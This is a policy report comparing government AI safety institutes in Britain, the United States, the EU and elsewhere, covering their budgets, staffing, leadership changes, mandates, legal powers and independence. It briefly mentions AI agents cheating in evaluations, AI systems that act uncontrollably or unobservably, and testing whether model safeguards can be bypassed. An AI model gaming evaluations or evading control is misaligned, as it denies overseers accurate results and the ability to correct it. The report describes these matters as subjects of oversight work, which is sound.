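All of these entries except Australia's come from the Centre for Future Generations, which judged Canada's funding modest but stable. It expected the EU's funding to be stable too, because the AI Office has a law to enforce, but could not tell how large it would be after the initial sum. It also could not tell how much of Singapore's grant was left when the institute opened. Japan's and France's budgets may well be part of larger agencies' budgets, and outsiders would struggle to separate them.

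Australia's figure comes from hey.paris, a commentary site, which contrasted it with the jobs the new institute was advertising. The jobs covered chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, hacking, loss of control, influence operations and wider social risks. Those are nearly all the subjects that Britain's institute studies with a much larger budget.

### What the size of a budget measures

A budget is better evidence of a government's priorities than a speech, because money spent on testing models can't be spent on anything else. The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, used this reasoning to criticize the United States in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers on AI Safety* (2024). It found that the US had announced less money for its institute than Britain, the EU, Canada or Singapore, despite investing far more in AI than any other country with an institute. It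 also argued that an institute without money can do little to improve testing methods, which opponents of mandatory testing often say are too immature.

The EU had not said how long its €46.5 million would last, so the group comparing yearly budgets assumed five years, or €9.3 million a year. If the money was for one year, the yearly figure would be five times higher, and a ranking of budgets could be quite different.

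Budgets also pay for different work. The EU's money supports a regulator, while Singapore's grant went to a center for trust in digital technology more generally. In the United States, the $10 million for the center is part of the $55 million for NIST's AI research, and some of the other $45 million pays for measurement science that the center can use. Britain's budget is 8.9 times the center's $10 million, but only 1.6 times the full $55 million. The second figure surely understates Britain's lead, since the $55 million pays for a good deal besides testing frontier models. But the British institute has to pay for nearly everything out of one budget line, while the American center is part of a large laboratory with other scientists, buildings and equipment.

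Budgets leave out some of what institutes need. The UK institute pays nothing for early access to unreleased models, and it could do far less without that access. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits (prepaid use of AI models) from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits are a poor substitute for cash. They can't pay salaries, their face value may be well above what they cost the companies, and the lab would have a problem if either company stopped providing them.

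Small institutes can save money by using other people's tools. In May 2024 the UK institute released Inspect, a free software framework for testing models, which has over 100 ready-made evaluations according to hey.paris. Australia can build on it without paying to develop its own, but will still need people who can design new tests when the old ones become too easy. hey.paris also argues that a partner with only "a willingness to participate" brings too little to international work. A small budget can therefore be enough for an institute that specialises, but probably not for one that takes on every risk listed in Australia's job advertisements.

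Large differences in funding seem to affect results. Transformer compared the safety documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with its Mythos and Fable models, and found that they credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US center with finding none. Funding may not be the only reason. The administration had also stopped the center from publishing its assessments, and its staff may have found problems that the companies did not credit to them. Even so, the result is what one would expect if the UK institute had six to nine times the center's budget.

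The size of a budget also doesn't show which goals a government is paying for. Gates and Szakal list testing for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats among the uses of the $28 million request, but they first list speeding up AI innovation, spreading American AI abroad and securing "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". If Congress grants the request, the center's budget will more than double, but its spending on safety testing will depend on how it divides the money.

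## Staff and directors

An institute with a bigger budget still has to find people who can run the tests. Experience matters most when a model does badly, because the tester has to judge whether the model or the test is at fault. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, worked out what the US center would need to do its job. It describes evaluators trying different software setups around a model until they find what works best. They then read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, used brute force or failed because the question was faulty.

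IFP expects an institute to need fewer engineers once it has built its tests, because a good test can run for years before it needs a major update. That seems optimistic, given how quickly models outgrow tests.

### Pay, nationality and clearance

AI companies compete for the same people and pay more. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops at grade GS-15, which pays $195,200 a year in Washington, according to IFP. IFP thinks the center's scientists and engineers need at least that much. To pay senior researchers more, the center would have to use special grades for senior specialists or posts outside the normal hiring system.

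A salary at the cap costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. IFP also adds fixed percentages for further overheads, contractors and computing. On those assumptions, the center's roughly $15 million for 2026 would pay for about 33 people, and the $84 million a year that IFP recommends would pay for about 185.

Britain uses an allowance to pay AI Security Institute staff outside the civil service's pay framework for digital specialists. The institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 recruitment notice, lists pay of £65,000 to £145,000 for most technical staff. At the top level, the £145,000 consists of a £74,605 base salary and a £70,395 "technical allowance". The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base salary, so it comes to about £21,600 a year instead of the roughly £42,000 it would be on the full amount.

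At $1.34 to the pound, £145,000 is about $194,000, almost exactly the American cap, so ordinary pay can't explain why the UK institute has so many more staff. The same salary may buy more in London than in San Francisco, where the US center has one of its two offices, but the difference in budgets probably matters more.

The British government offered the AI Security Institute's top scientist a salary well above the normal range. The institute's *Chief Research Officer* advertisement, from June 2026, offered £230,000 to £240,000. Its *Director AISI* advertisement, from the same month, offered £100,000 to £162,500, at least £67,500 less, although it described the two as "equal co-leaders".

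In the United States, CAISI requires every employee to be a US citizen, according to its careers page. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and will sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page, though it applies stricter rules to policy and administrative staff.

Security clearance requirements partly offset that advantage. Not every British role requires clearance, but the two more common levels usually require at least two years' recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves to London from abroad can start work but may have to wait two years for access to more sensitive material.

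### Tours of duty and borrowed staff

Some staff also stay for about two years. In 2024 the UK body, then still called the AI Safety Institute, advertised a technical post that could be held for 12 to 24 months on loan from another part of government or on secondment from an outside employer. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wants something similar in the United States. FedScoop reported that he told Congress in July 2026 that the center should be able to bring in talented people "for tours of duty".

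Short postings suit people who would never make a career in government, and they keep an institute's knowledge current. They also require the institute to recruit constantly. Someone on a two-year posting who needs security clearance may leave at about the time it is granted.

The US center can also borrow people. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets it take staff on temporary assignment, for example from universities, and other federal agencies can lend it employees while continuing to pay them. IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the center and calls such arrangements stopgaps that would not be enough even for the smaller one, at $26 million a year. One of the center's teams also takes researchers through a National Academies program with two application rounds a year. Germany is staffing its new institute from two existing agencies, and in September 2025 the British and American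 governments agreed to exchange "talent" between their institutes, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

Institutes can also pay for expertise without hiring anyone. The UK institute's Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 research teams around the world. But grant-funded teams can't easily take part in confidential tests of unreleased models.

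GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes a course on frontier AI that a specialist named Wallich developed with a colleague at the UK institute. The course has reached over 400 civil servants. Wallich now manages a fellowship meant to ease hiring bottlenecks in AI safety. He thinks public institutions are not adding safety staff as fast as companies are expanding AI research.

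In late 2026, however, neither of the two best-known institutes was looking for many testers. At the end of September the US center listed six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships, and said that none of them was hiring. On November 23, a month after the Treasury announced its extra £120 million, the UK institute had no open technical roles, though it was still inviting expressions of interest from researchers. The number of posts currently seems to limit both institutes at least as much as the number of applicants does.

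### Counting the staff

The UK's AI Security Institute had just over 30 technical staff in May 2024. By June 2026 it had over 100, in an organization of about 200 that also covers policy, operations, delivery and national security work.

About half the staff are therefore technical, a much smaller share than IFP's estimate implies. IFP assumes six to ten technical people for each member of support staff and describes this ratio as in line with the UK institute's. At six to one, an institute of 200 would have about 170 technical staff. IFP probably excludes from its "support" category many of the policy and national security staff whom the British total includes.

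The American figure has the same problem. Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times the US center's staff. That would put the center at fewer than about 67 people if the comparison covers total staff, or perhaps 35 at most if it covers only technical staff. IFP's cost figures imply about 33 people, which would fit either reading, but the real number could be higher if the center had borrowed staff who weren't in its budget.

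The available staff numbers for the EU and Japan are unofficial. veda.ng, a personal website, gives about 125 people for the EU AI Office and about 23 for Japan's institute, which the Japanese government has said it will double in size. The site contrasts the EU's "125-person office" with a "100-person lab", apparently the UK institute, but this compares the EU's total staff with only the UK's technical staff. The UK institute has more staff in total.

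| Body | Staff | Date and source | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | About 200, of whom over 100 technical | June 2026, official | All functions |
| US center | Less than a third of the UK's | July 2026, Transformer | Unclear whether total or technical |
| EU AI Office | About 125 | 2026, veda.ng, unofficial | Apparently everyone, including enforcement |
| Japan | About 23 | 2026, veda.ng, unofficial | No split |

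Official headcounts for the institutes in South Korea, Singapore, Canada and France are hard to find. Singapore's institute grew out of an existing center, so even a published total might include people who do other work.

Australia's institute was still being set up in May 2026, when the Australian broadcaster ABC News (2026) reported that Kate Conroy had started as its first general manager. The department confirmed her appointment but gave her title as general manager for "AI governance" and said her team was working to establish the institute, so she may well have other duties.

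Part-time leaders also make the count less clear. Jade Leung, the UK institute's chief technology officer, became the prime minister's AI adviser in August 2025 and began splitting her time between the two jobs (Markson, 2025, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*).

### The American directors

Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US center, resigned after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025. Her departure left the international network of institutes without a chair until July, when members elected Oliver Ilott, the UK institute's director, according to THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair*. The center has also lost other staff, but the Associated Press report that ABC News carried in November 2026 gives no number or dates for these "departures."

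In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI researcher who had most recently worked at Anthropic, but he lasted less than a week. Transformer reported that the White House removed him after four days, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that officials asked him to resign after the White House realized where he had worked. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, had declared the company a "supply chain risk to national security".

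The government gave a milder account. A Commerce Department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had chosen to go in another direction, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*. By this account, Burns was still onboarding when the department selected someone else, so he never really led the center. The Daily Signal, which published the story, corrected an earlier line that described Burns as leaving the center. The two accounts differ on whether he had started, but neither includes a complaint about his competence.

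His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent three years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned on or shortly before July 20, after about three months. A department official then said those involved had understood from the start that the appointment was interim, according to *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026).

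In its April statement, the department called Fall "the next Director", listed what he would bring to the job, and gave no hint that the appointment was temporary. However, Bennet also reported that Arvind Raman, the new head of NIST, had spent recent weeks assessing candidates for the permanent post, which suggests that the search began before Fall left.

Critics thought the center had lost its place in the government. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* noted that the administration gave no reason for the resignation and that the center was not among the agencies named in Gold Eagle, a White House cybersecurity program launched that month. Transformer had already described the center as "sidelined" in decisions about Anthropic's models. Having little influence could have given Fall, the interim director, a reason to leave, but no public statement from Fall confirms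 this.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that Raman took over as acting director. He was previously dean of engineering at Purdue University, and NIST (2026) had announced his confirmation as its director only on July 6. Because the center reports directly to the director of NIST, Raman now oversees his own work as acting director while also running the rest of a billion-dollar agency.

Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November 8. CNA reported in October that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, a large share of the leadership in an organization with a few dozen people.

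### The British directors

The UK institute has also had three directors since 2023, two of them in the past sixteen months. Ilott, the founding director, became interim director general for AI at the institute's parent department in August 2025. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, still lists the institute among his responsibilities. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced him as interim director and stayed for about a year.

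In August 2026 Beaumont went back to GCHQ and Henry de Zoete took over, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete, a technology entrepreneur, had helped to set up the institute. Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026) reported that he had also advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the EU. A Labour government appointed him despite his long association with the opposition. In Washington, by contrast, a link to one company was apparently enough to end an appointment, though the two cases differ in many ways.

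The business committee of the House of Commons asked in July to meet the institute and got no confirmation until September, when the institute offered a date in a parliamentary recess. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, complained in a letter to de Zoete, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that public institutions should not treat Parliament this way. The change of director and the breakup of the parent department both happened in those weeks and may explain some of the delay.

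In June 2026 the AI Security Institute's *About* page listed Geoffrey Irving as chief scientist. By late November its careers page listed him as the former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. Still, Britain never left the institute without a full-time head for long, and two of its directors had previously held senior government jobs. Britain also asks the new director to stay for at least three years, though this is not binding.

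### Hiring from the companies under test

Burns's removal exposed a problem every institute has. Many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked for a developer, and an institute that hires them gets staff with friends, loyalties and perhaps shares at the companies they will test. The UK institute advertises these connections. Its *About* page noted that Leung had led the governance team at OpenAI, and that Irving and the research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford.

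A government could exclude such people. That would have ruled out Leung and probably Irving in Britain, and Paul Christiano in the United States. Christiano led work on aligning models at OpenAI and was the center's head of AI safety in July 2026. His presence also suggests that Burns was not removed under a general rule. Burns had worked at OpenAI too, and none of the reports mentions that as an objection. The objection seems to have been to one company that was fighting with the administration.

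There is a better argument for keeping Burns out than the one reports attribute to the White House. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's new models, and the company said in its defense that researchers from the center had tested its safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If the center's director had just come from Anthropic, few people would have given that finding much weight, even if it was correct.

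That argument only requires keeping Burns away from decisions about Anthropic, which is roughly what a cooling-off period does. US ethics rules already expect federal employees to stay out of matters involving an employer they left within the past year if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency approves. This works well enough for an ordinary tester, because a colleague can test the Anthropic model instead, but it works badly for a director. Burns had worked at two of the few frontier AI companies, and if he had stayed out of decisions about both, a deputy would have run much of the center's most important work.

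Making him wait a year before starting would have harmed the center in a different way. Openly available models are only months behind closed ones at hacking, so knowledge of how a leading laboratory built its systems a year ago is well out of date.

Restrictions on people leaving an institute are even harder to reconcile with short postings. A tester on a two-year posting will need another job soon, and the obvious employers are the companies whose models they have been testing. Without any restriction, testers have a reason to be lenient with a future employer, but a ban on joining these companies would discourage many good applicants. A narrower rule that let people take the job but barred them from handling the company's dealings with the institute would deter fewer of them.

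Disclosure is less burdensome than any of these measures, but it would have changed little in Burns's case. His time at Anthropic was publicly known. If the Post's account is right, the White House failed to notice it until after his appointment. Earlier disclosure would have avoided a public reversal, but the administration would presumably have rejected him anyway, because it had no rule setting out which past jobs were acceptable and on what conditions.

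A government could use someone like Burns by adopting the British arrangement of two equal leaders, in which the director handles policy, national security and operations and the chief research officer sets the scientific direction. The director could be someone with no ties to a developer, and the chief research officer could be a scientist from industry who would stay out of decisions about a former employer. The Commerce Department could have hired both Fall and Burns this way.

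## Mandates and legal powers

An AI safety institute's mandate is the set of tasks its government has assigned to it. Its legal powers are the things it can make others do, such as hand over a model or pay a fine. Most institutes have a long list of tasks but no powers over companies. An institute's name is a poor guide to its mandate or powers. For example, the US center changed its name in autumn 2026 but kept its task list almost word for word.

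The tasks mostly fall into five roles, and many institutes combine several:

- An evaluator tests models and reports what they can do and how well their safeguards hold.
- A standards body writes methods and guidelines that others can usually choose whether to follow.
- A research funder pays outside scientists.
- A coordinator brings together ministries, companies or foreign institutes that each do part of the job.
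- A regulator enforces a law and can punish those who break it.

| Government | Main roles | Where the mandate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Evaluator, research funder | Policy paper of November 2023 |
| United States | Standards body, evaluator, contact point for industry | Commerce secretary's statement of June 2025 |
| Japan | Coordinator, standards body | Government decision, 2024 |
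| South Korea | Evaluator, research body | AI Basic Act, Article 12 |
| Singapore | Research body, evaluator | Government's choice of an existing center |
| Canada | Research funder, coordinator | Government program, 2024 |
| France | Coordinator of existing agencies | Government decision, with no new legal entity |
| Australia | Evaluator, adviser to regulators | Government announcement, November 2025 |
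| European Union | Regulator, evaluator, standards body | AI Act |

### Britain: evaluator and research funder

In the 2023 policy paper that set up the institute, the British government wrote that it "is not a regulator". DSIT's main reasons for having the state test models anyway were that testing for national security risks requires secret knowledge only governments hold, and that nobody outside the companies could check the companies' own results. The department also thought the institute could act as a go-between for AI companies, because competition law and intellectual property concerns limit what they can tell one another.

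The government also gave the institute a research role, limited to work that universities and companies could not or would not take on. By 2025 this included funding outside researchers. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* invited researchers anywhere in the world to apply for grants of up to £200,000 each for work on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse and keeping highly capable systems under human control.

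According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page in November 2026, the institute's mission was to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI and to "develop and test mitigations". This emphasises fixing problems more than the aim ministers set in 2023, which was to minimise surprise.

In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most advanced models. Such rules might have made some of the institute's requests mandatory, but early access is still voluntary.

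### The United States: standards body and industry contact

NIST usually produces measurement methods and standards that companies adopt by choice, and the center's mandate is similar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) made the center industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. Its first listed task is to develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards. In early 2026 the center asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft guide to automated tests of language models.

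It also signed an agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to help evaluate AI products when the government buys them, NIST reported. This may matter more than the guidelines, which companies can ignore, because an agency can refuse to buy a product that did badly in testing.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had no permanent basis in law as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick changed its tasks in June 2025 by issuing a statement, and a successor could do the same until Congress passes a bill like H.R. 9363.

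In June 2026 the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's Executive Order 14409, gave the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the power to decide which AI models are "covered frontier models". A model is covered if its hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

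The order calls for consulting the Commerce Department, through NIST, on the design of this system, but does not name NIST among the officials the NSA director should consult when making the decision. The center's mandate covers "unclassified evaluations", so the omission makes some sense, but it leaves the government's main AI testing body with a limited role in the main federal AI testing scheme.

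### Six other arrangements

The Japan AI Safety Institute answers to several ministries, which coordinate its work through a joint council. It has no powers over developers and has concentrated on guidance. In its guide to handling AI incidents, the institute starts from the premise that "incidents are inevitable" and argues that existing incident procedures do not adequately cover AI systems that act for reasons nobody can see or behave in ways nobody can control. It therefore asks organizations to assess whether they can observe what a system is doing and contain it.

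South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a basis in statute. Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an institute and lists tasks such as analyzing risks and developing evaluation methods, but it does not require the minister to run one, which limits the institute's legal protection. The ministry, rather than the institute, has the power to investigate and fine companies. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines.

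Singapore made a digital trust center at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. According to the Centre for Future Generations, its work covers testing, safer model design and ways to show where AI-generated content came from. By 2024 the Singapore center had tested a frontier model by attacking it, while the EU's much larger office had no similar work to show.

Canada splits its AI safety research between government and universities. The National Research Council leads projects on the government's own priorities, while the research organization CIFAR funds projects that academics propose. Funding academics gets experts working on AI safety without the government hiring them. It is less suited to testing an unreleased model at short notice, because professors choose their own subjects and rarely hold security clearances.

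France's institute, INESIA, is closer to a partnership. In 2024 the country's main effort was an evaluation center run by Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national measurement laboratory. In January 2025 the government joined these two with the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a state unit of data specialists, under the name INESIA. Each partner kept its own staff and mandate. Australia plans for its institute to test models and advise the country's regulators, who would enforce existing laws.

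### The EU AI Office: a regulator that tests

The AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. If these are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and the developer must provide access, which can include the source code. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, and can restrict a model or remove it from the European market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

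Developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The powers were only four months old in December 2026, and the Commission's record under a similar law suggests that fines will take time. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, against X in December 2023 and fined the company two years later. Companies may also hand over information once they know the Commission could demand it, and outsiders would see little sign of that.

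The EU still relies partly on voluntary cooperation. In 2025 the Commission approved a code of practice that developers can sign to show that they meet the AI Act's requirements. Most of the large American developers signed at least part of it, but Meta refused. A company that does not sign still has to obey the Act, but it loses an easier way of proving compliance. In Britain and the United States, companies can legally refuse to cooperate with the institute.

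### What the new names changed

Critics of the 2025 renamings complained that governments had swapped "safety" for "security". The evidence for this differs somewhat between the official texts and the test programs.

| Renaming | Kept | Added | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, risks from the models themselves | A criminal misuse team, covering fraud and child sexual abuse images | Bias and freedom of speech |
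| US, June 2025 | Tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks; voluntary agreements | Rival countries' systems, backdoors, foreign influence, resisting foreign regulation | Public safety and individual rights as stated concerns |
| US, autumn 2026 | The June 2025 tasks | None | None, though "AI" became "SI" |

Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that the institute would drop its focus on bias, free speech "and the risks of AI", and turn to cybersecurity and crime. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* confirms that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and announces a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. In it, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that the institute's work "won't change", which is hard to reconcile with dropping its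 work on bias.

The institute continued to work on the risks of AI, contrary to the claim that it would drop them. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the House of Commons science committee, that the country had to consider dangers from AI models themselves as well as from their misuse. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from anywhere, whether open or closed. By May, techUK (2025) described a research program that included models' autonomous behavior, large-scale disruption to society and the manipulation of people's opinions. Manipulation had been on the government's 2023 list of societal impacts, so even that category partly survived.

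The founding paper had already put both safety and security within the institute's scope. Its evaluation priorities included bias and systemic discrimination, but not freedom of speech. Kyle said his department would handle those subjects through other projects, such as a competition to fund ways of making AI fairer. His department no longer exists, so the work now depends on whichever ministry inherited it.

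The American change went further on paper. In 2024 the US body's remit ran "across the spectrum of risks", including risks to public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024). Its 2025 remit gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of the "demonstrable risks" it should focus on, and includes tracking international competition and helping ensure American dominance of AI standards. Carvao (2025), writing a month after the change, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness.

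Tom's Hardware concluded in 2026 that the center's core work, its testing, had stayed largely the same. Carvao's judgment can also be right, because it was about the center's priorities. The center's description of itself had changed. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center, starting with spreading AI through the American economy and including tracking competition with China. None mentioned testing models for dangerous abilities, though one was the secure deployment of American AI. Yet six weeks later the center announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations.

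The word "demonstrable" could still limit the center's work. It is easy to demonstrate that a model can find a software flaw, but much harder to demonstrate in advance that people might lose control of a model. A director who wanted to avoid studying loss of control could cite the mandate. So far the staff do not seem to have read it that narrowly. The center has published a piece on AI agents cheating in evaluations, and by November 2026 it had issued practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of models.

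The autumn 2026 task list on the center's NIST page is nearly the same as the 2025 version apart from "SI". In the new list, the center works on standards with "NIST staff" rather than NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Both lists cover the same risks.

### What developers hand over

The center tests unreleased American models under agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as memoranda of understanding that would give the US body access to major new models before and after release. It would also research risks with the companies and suggest safety improvements, working closely with the British institute. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding.

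Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, their agreements were new. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, also mentions "renegotiated" partnerships. These were with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had revised their 2024 agreements to match the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. With the three new agreements, all the major American frontier developers were taking part.

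Developers often give the center versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A public model may refuse to help with a weapon, so testers learn little about what it knows. Someone might later bypass the safeguards, or steal the model and remove them. Testing without safeguards shows how much harm would then be possible, while testing with them shows how hard they are to bypass. An outside body needs both results to judge the risk of a release.

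The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, so government specialists can use secret information about weapons or hacking without showing it to the company. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that the center convenes.

The center reported more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased. That is about two a month if the count began with the August 2024 agreements, which is plausible for a staff of a few dozen, but the rate doesn't show how thorough the evaluations were. The center did not explain whether two tests of the same model counted twice, or whether a quick check counted the same as a study lasting weeks. It later stopped publishing its reports on particular systems, so outsiders can't work this out.

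Under these agreements, the center can tell a company what it found, and the company decides what to do about it. On the day the center announced the three new deals, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration lacked the authority to require testing before release. They proposed building a voluntary system from tools that the center and the federal cybersecurity agency already had. The executive order issued a month later adopted a voluntary approach, and it states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing.

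According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, the government imposed its export controls on Anthropic ten days after the order, citing verbal evidence and reporting no expert-led evaluation. Cato called the result "a licensing system in disguise". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, took much the same view of the unpublished August testing framework in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

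The complaint deserves some weight because it comes from two think tanks that disagree about most regulation. The center has no power to block a model, but it belongs to the same department as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls. In his 2025 statement, Lutnick told the center to collaborate with the bureau. A developer deciding how much to share therefore has to consider what the whole department could do, not just what the center's mandate allows. Cooperating may not help the developer either, since Anthropic's work with the center did not spare it the controls.

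### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The usual case for separation starts with trust, which was also the concern behind Pralle and colleagues' proposals for Germany. The Centre for Future Generations raised a similar concern about the EU AI Office in 2024. The best American evidence comes from spring 2026, when Anthropic renegotiated its agreement and kept working with the center while in court over the Pentagon's supply chain label. The company would probably have been more careful if the center had been part of the Pentagon.

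Trust affects how much access companies give testers. Models with their safeguards removed are among the most sensitive things a developer has, and companies have handed them over without any law requiring it. A regulator could demand the same access, but an uncooperative company could provide the minimum, late and with little explanation. Testers also need engineers to answer questions about how a model works, and a legal order is a poor way to get that help.

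The third argument is speed. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations compared how quickly the new bodies filled their senior technical posts. The UK institute published its first progress report 81 days after it was founded, and the US body hired its head of AI safety within 74 days. The EU AI Office still had no head for its AI safety unit and no chief scientist after more than 104 days. The Centre suggested leaving risk assessment to a new scientific institution. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the AI Office was also preparing to enforce a large new law, and the Commission's hiring rules would have slowed it down even if it had had no powers.

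The main argument against separating institutes from regulators is that the institutes' findings are not binding. If an institute finds that a model gives serious help with a biological weapon and tells the developer, the developer can still release it. The company can also stop cooperating, as Britain learned with Mythos 5.1. Voluntary testing works best with companies that already care about the results, and those may not be the ones that most need testing.

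Leaving another body to act on an institute's findings, as defenders of separation might suggest, is difficult in practice. If the institute passes the details to a regulator, developers will treat it as part of the regulator. If it passes on only general lessons, as Pralle and colleagues propose, the regulator can't act against the specific model that raised concern. The June export controls showed a worse possibility, in which a government uses its powers without a published test to justify doing so.

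Combining the roles also creates a problem, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) identifies in Executive Order 14409. The NSA director both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the tests independently while the agencies keep the final decision. These centers already have secure facilities and take no money from the developers, but the extra step may be hard to fit into 30 days.

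The power to examine a model can be separated from the power to punish its developer, though they are often treated as inseparable in this argument. The United States has separated investigation from enforcement in aviation for decades. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can subpoena evidence, but it can't fine an airline or ground a plane. Its recommendations aren't binding, but the transportation secretary must formally respond to them within 90 days.

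An AI safety institute on that model would have a legal right to test new models but no power to fine developers. A regulator would have to respond publicly to the institute's findings or explain why it could not. The institute would lose some of the goodwill that now makes companies' engineers willing to talk to it. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how long the companies would keep cooperating without a legal obligation. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that the American order, despite its assurances about licensing, already sets up the kind of benchmark that a mandatory system would need.

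## Independence from ministers and AI companies

An institute is independent if it can publish a finding that ministers or AI companies dislike and still carry on working. Four questions give a rough measure of independence: who sets the work program, who can stop publication, who can dismiss the head, and who controls access to the models. The table compares the UK institute and the US center on these questions. For contrast, it includes the National Transportation Safety Board, the American crash investigator, whose independence Congress wrote into law.

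| Question | UK institute | US center | National Transportation Safety Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the work program? | Ministers set the mission, and the institute's leaders choose the research | The commerce secretary, who invited two White House officials to help manage the center | Congress, which requires it to investigate every civil aviation accident, and the board itself |
| Who can stop publication? | Ministers could, because no law protects its reports | White House officials did so in June 2026 | The law requires the board to publish its accident reports |
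| Who can dismiss the head? | The department, because the director is a civil servant | The commerce secretary and, in practice, the White House | The president, who by law needs a reason such as neglect of duty |
| Who controls access? | The developers, unless they publish the model's weights | The developers, unless they publish the model's weights | The board, which can subpoena evidence |

On paper the two institutes are about equally exposed to political interference, but their governments have treated them differently. British ministers rewrote the institute's priorities in 2025, but there is no public evidence that they have blocked a report. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute published its own results on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and announced that it would test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on the same basis. This is weak evidence of independence, since a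 British minister has little to lose from a report on Chinese models. Ministers would have more reason to suppress a finding that embarrassed a company on which Britain relies for early access to models, and the public might never know if they did.

The law has not fully protected the safety board either. President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) argues that recent Supreme Court rulings will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by independent agencies. One of those rulings, *Slaughter*, concerned the president's power to dismiss a federal trade commissioner.

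### The US center in 2026

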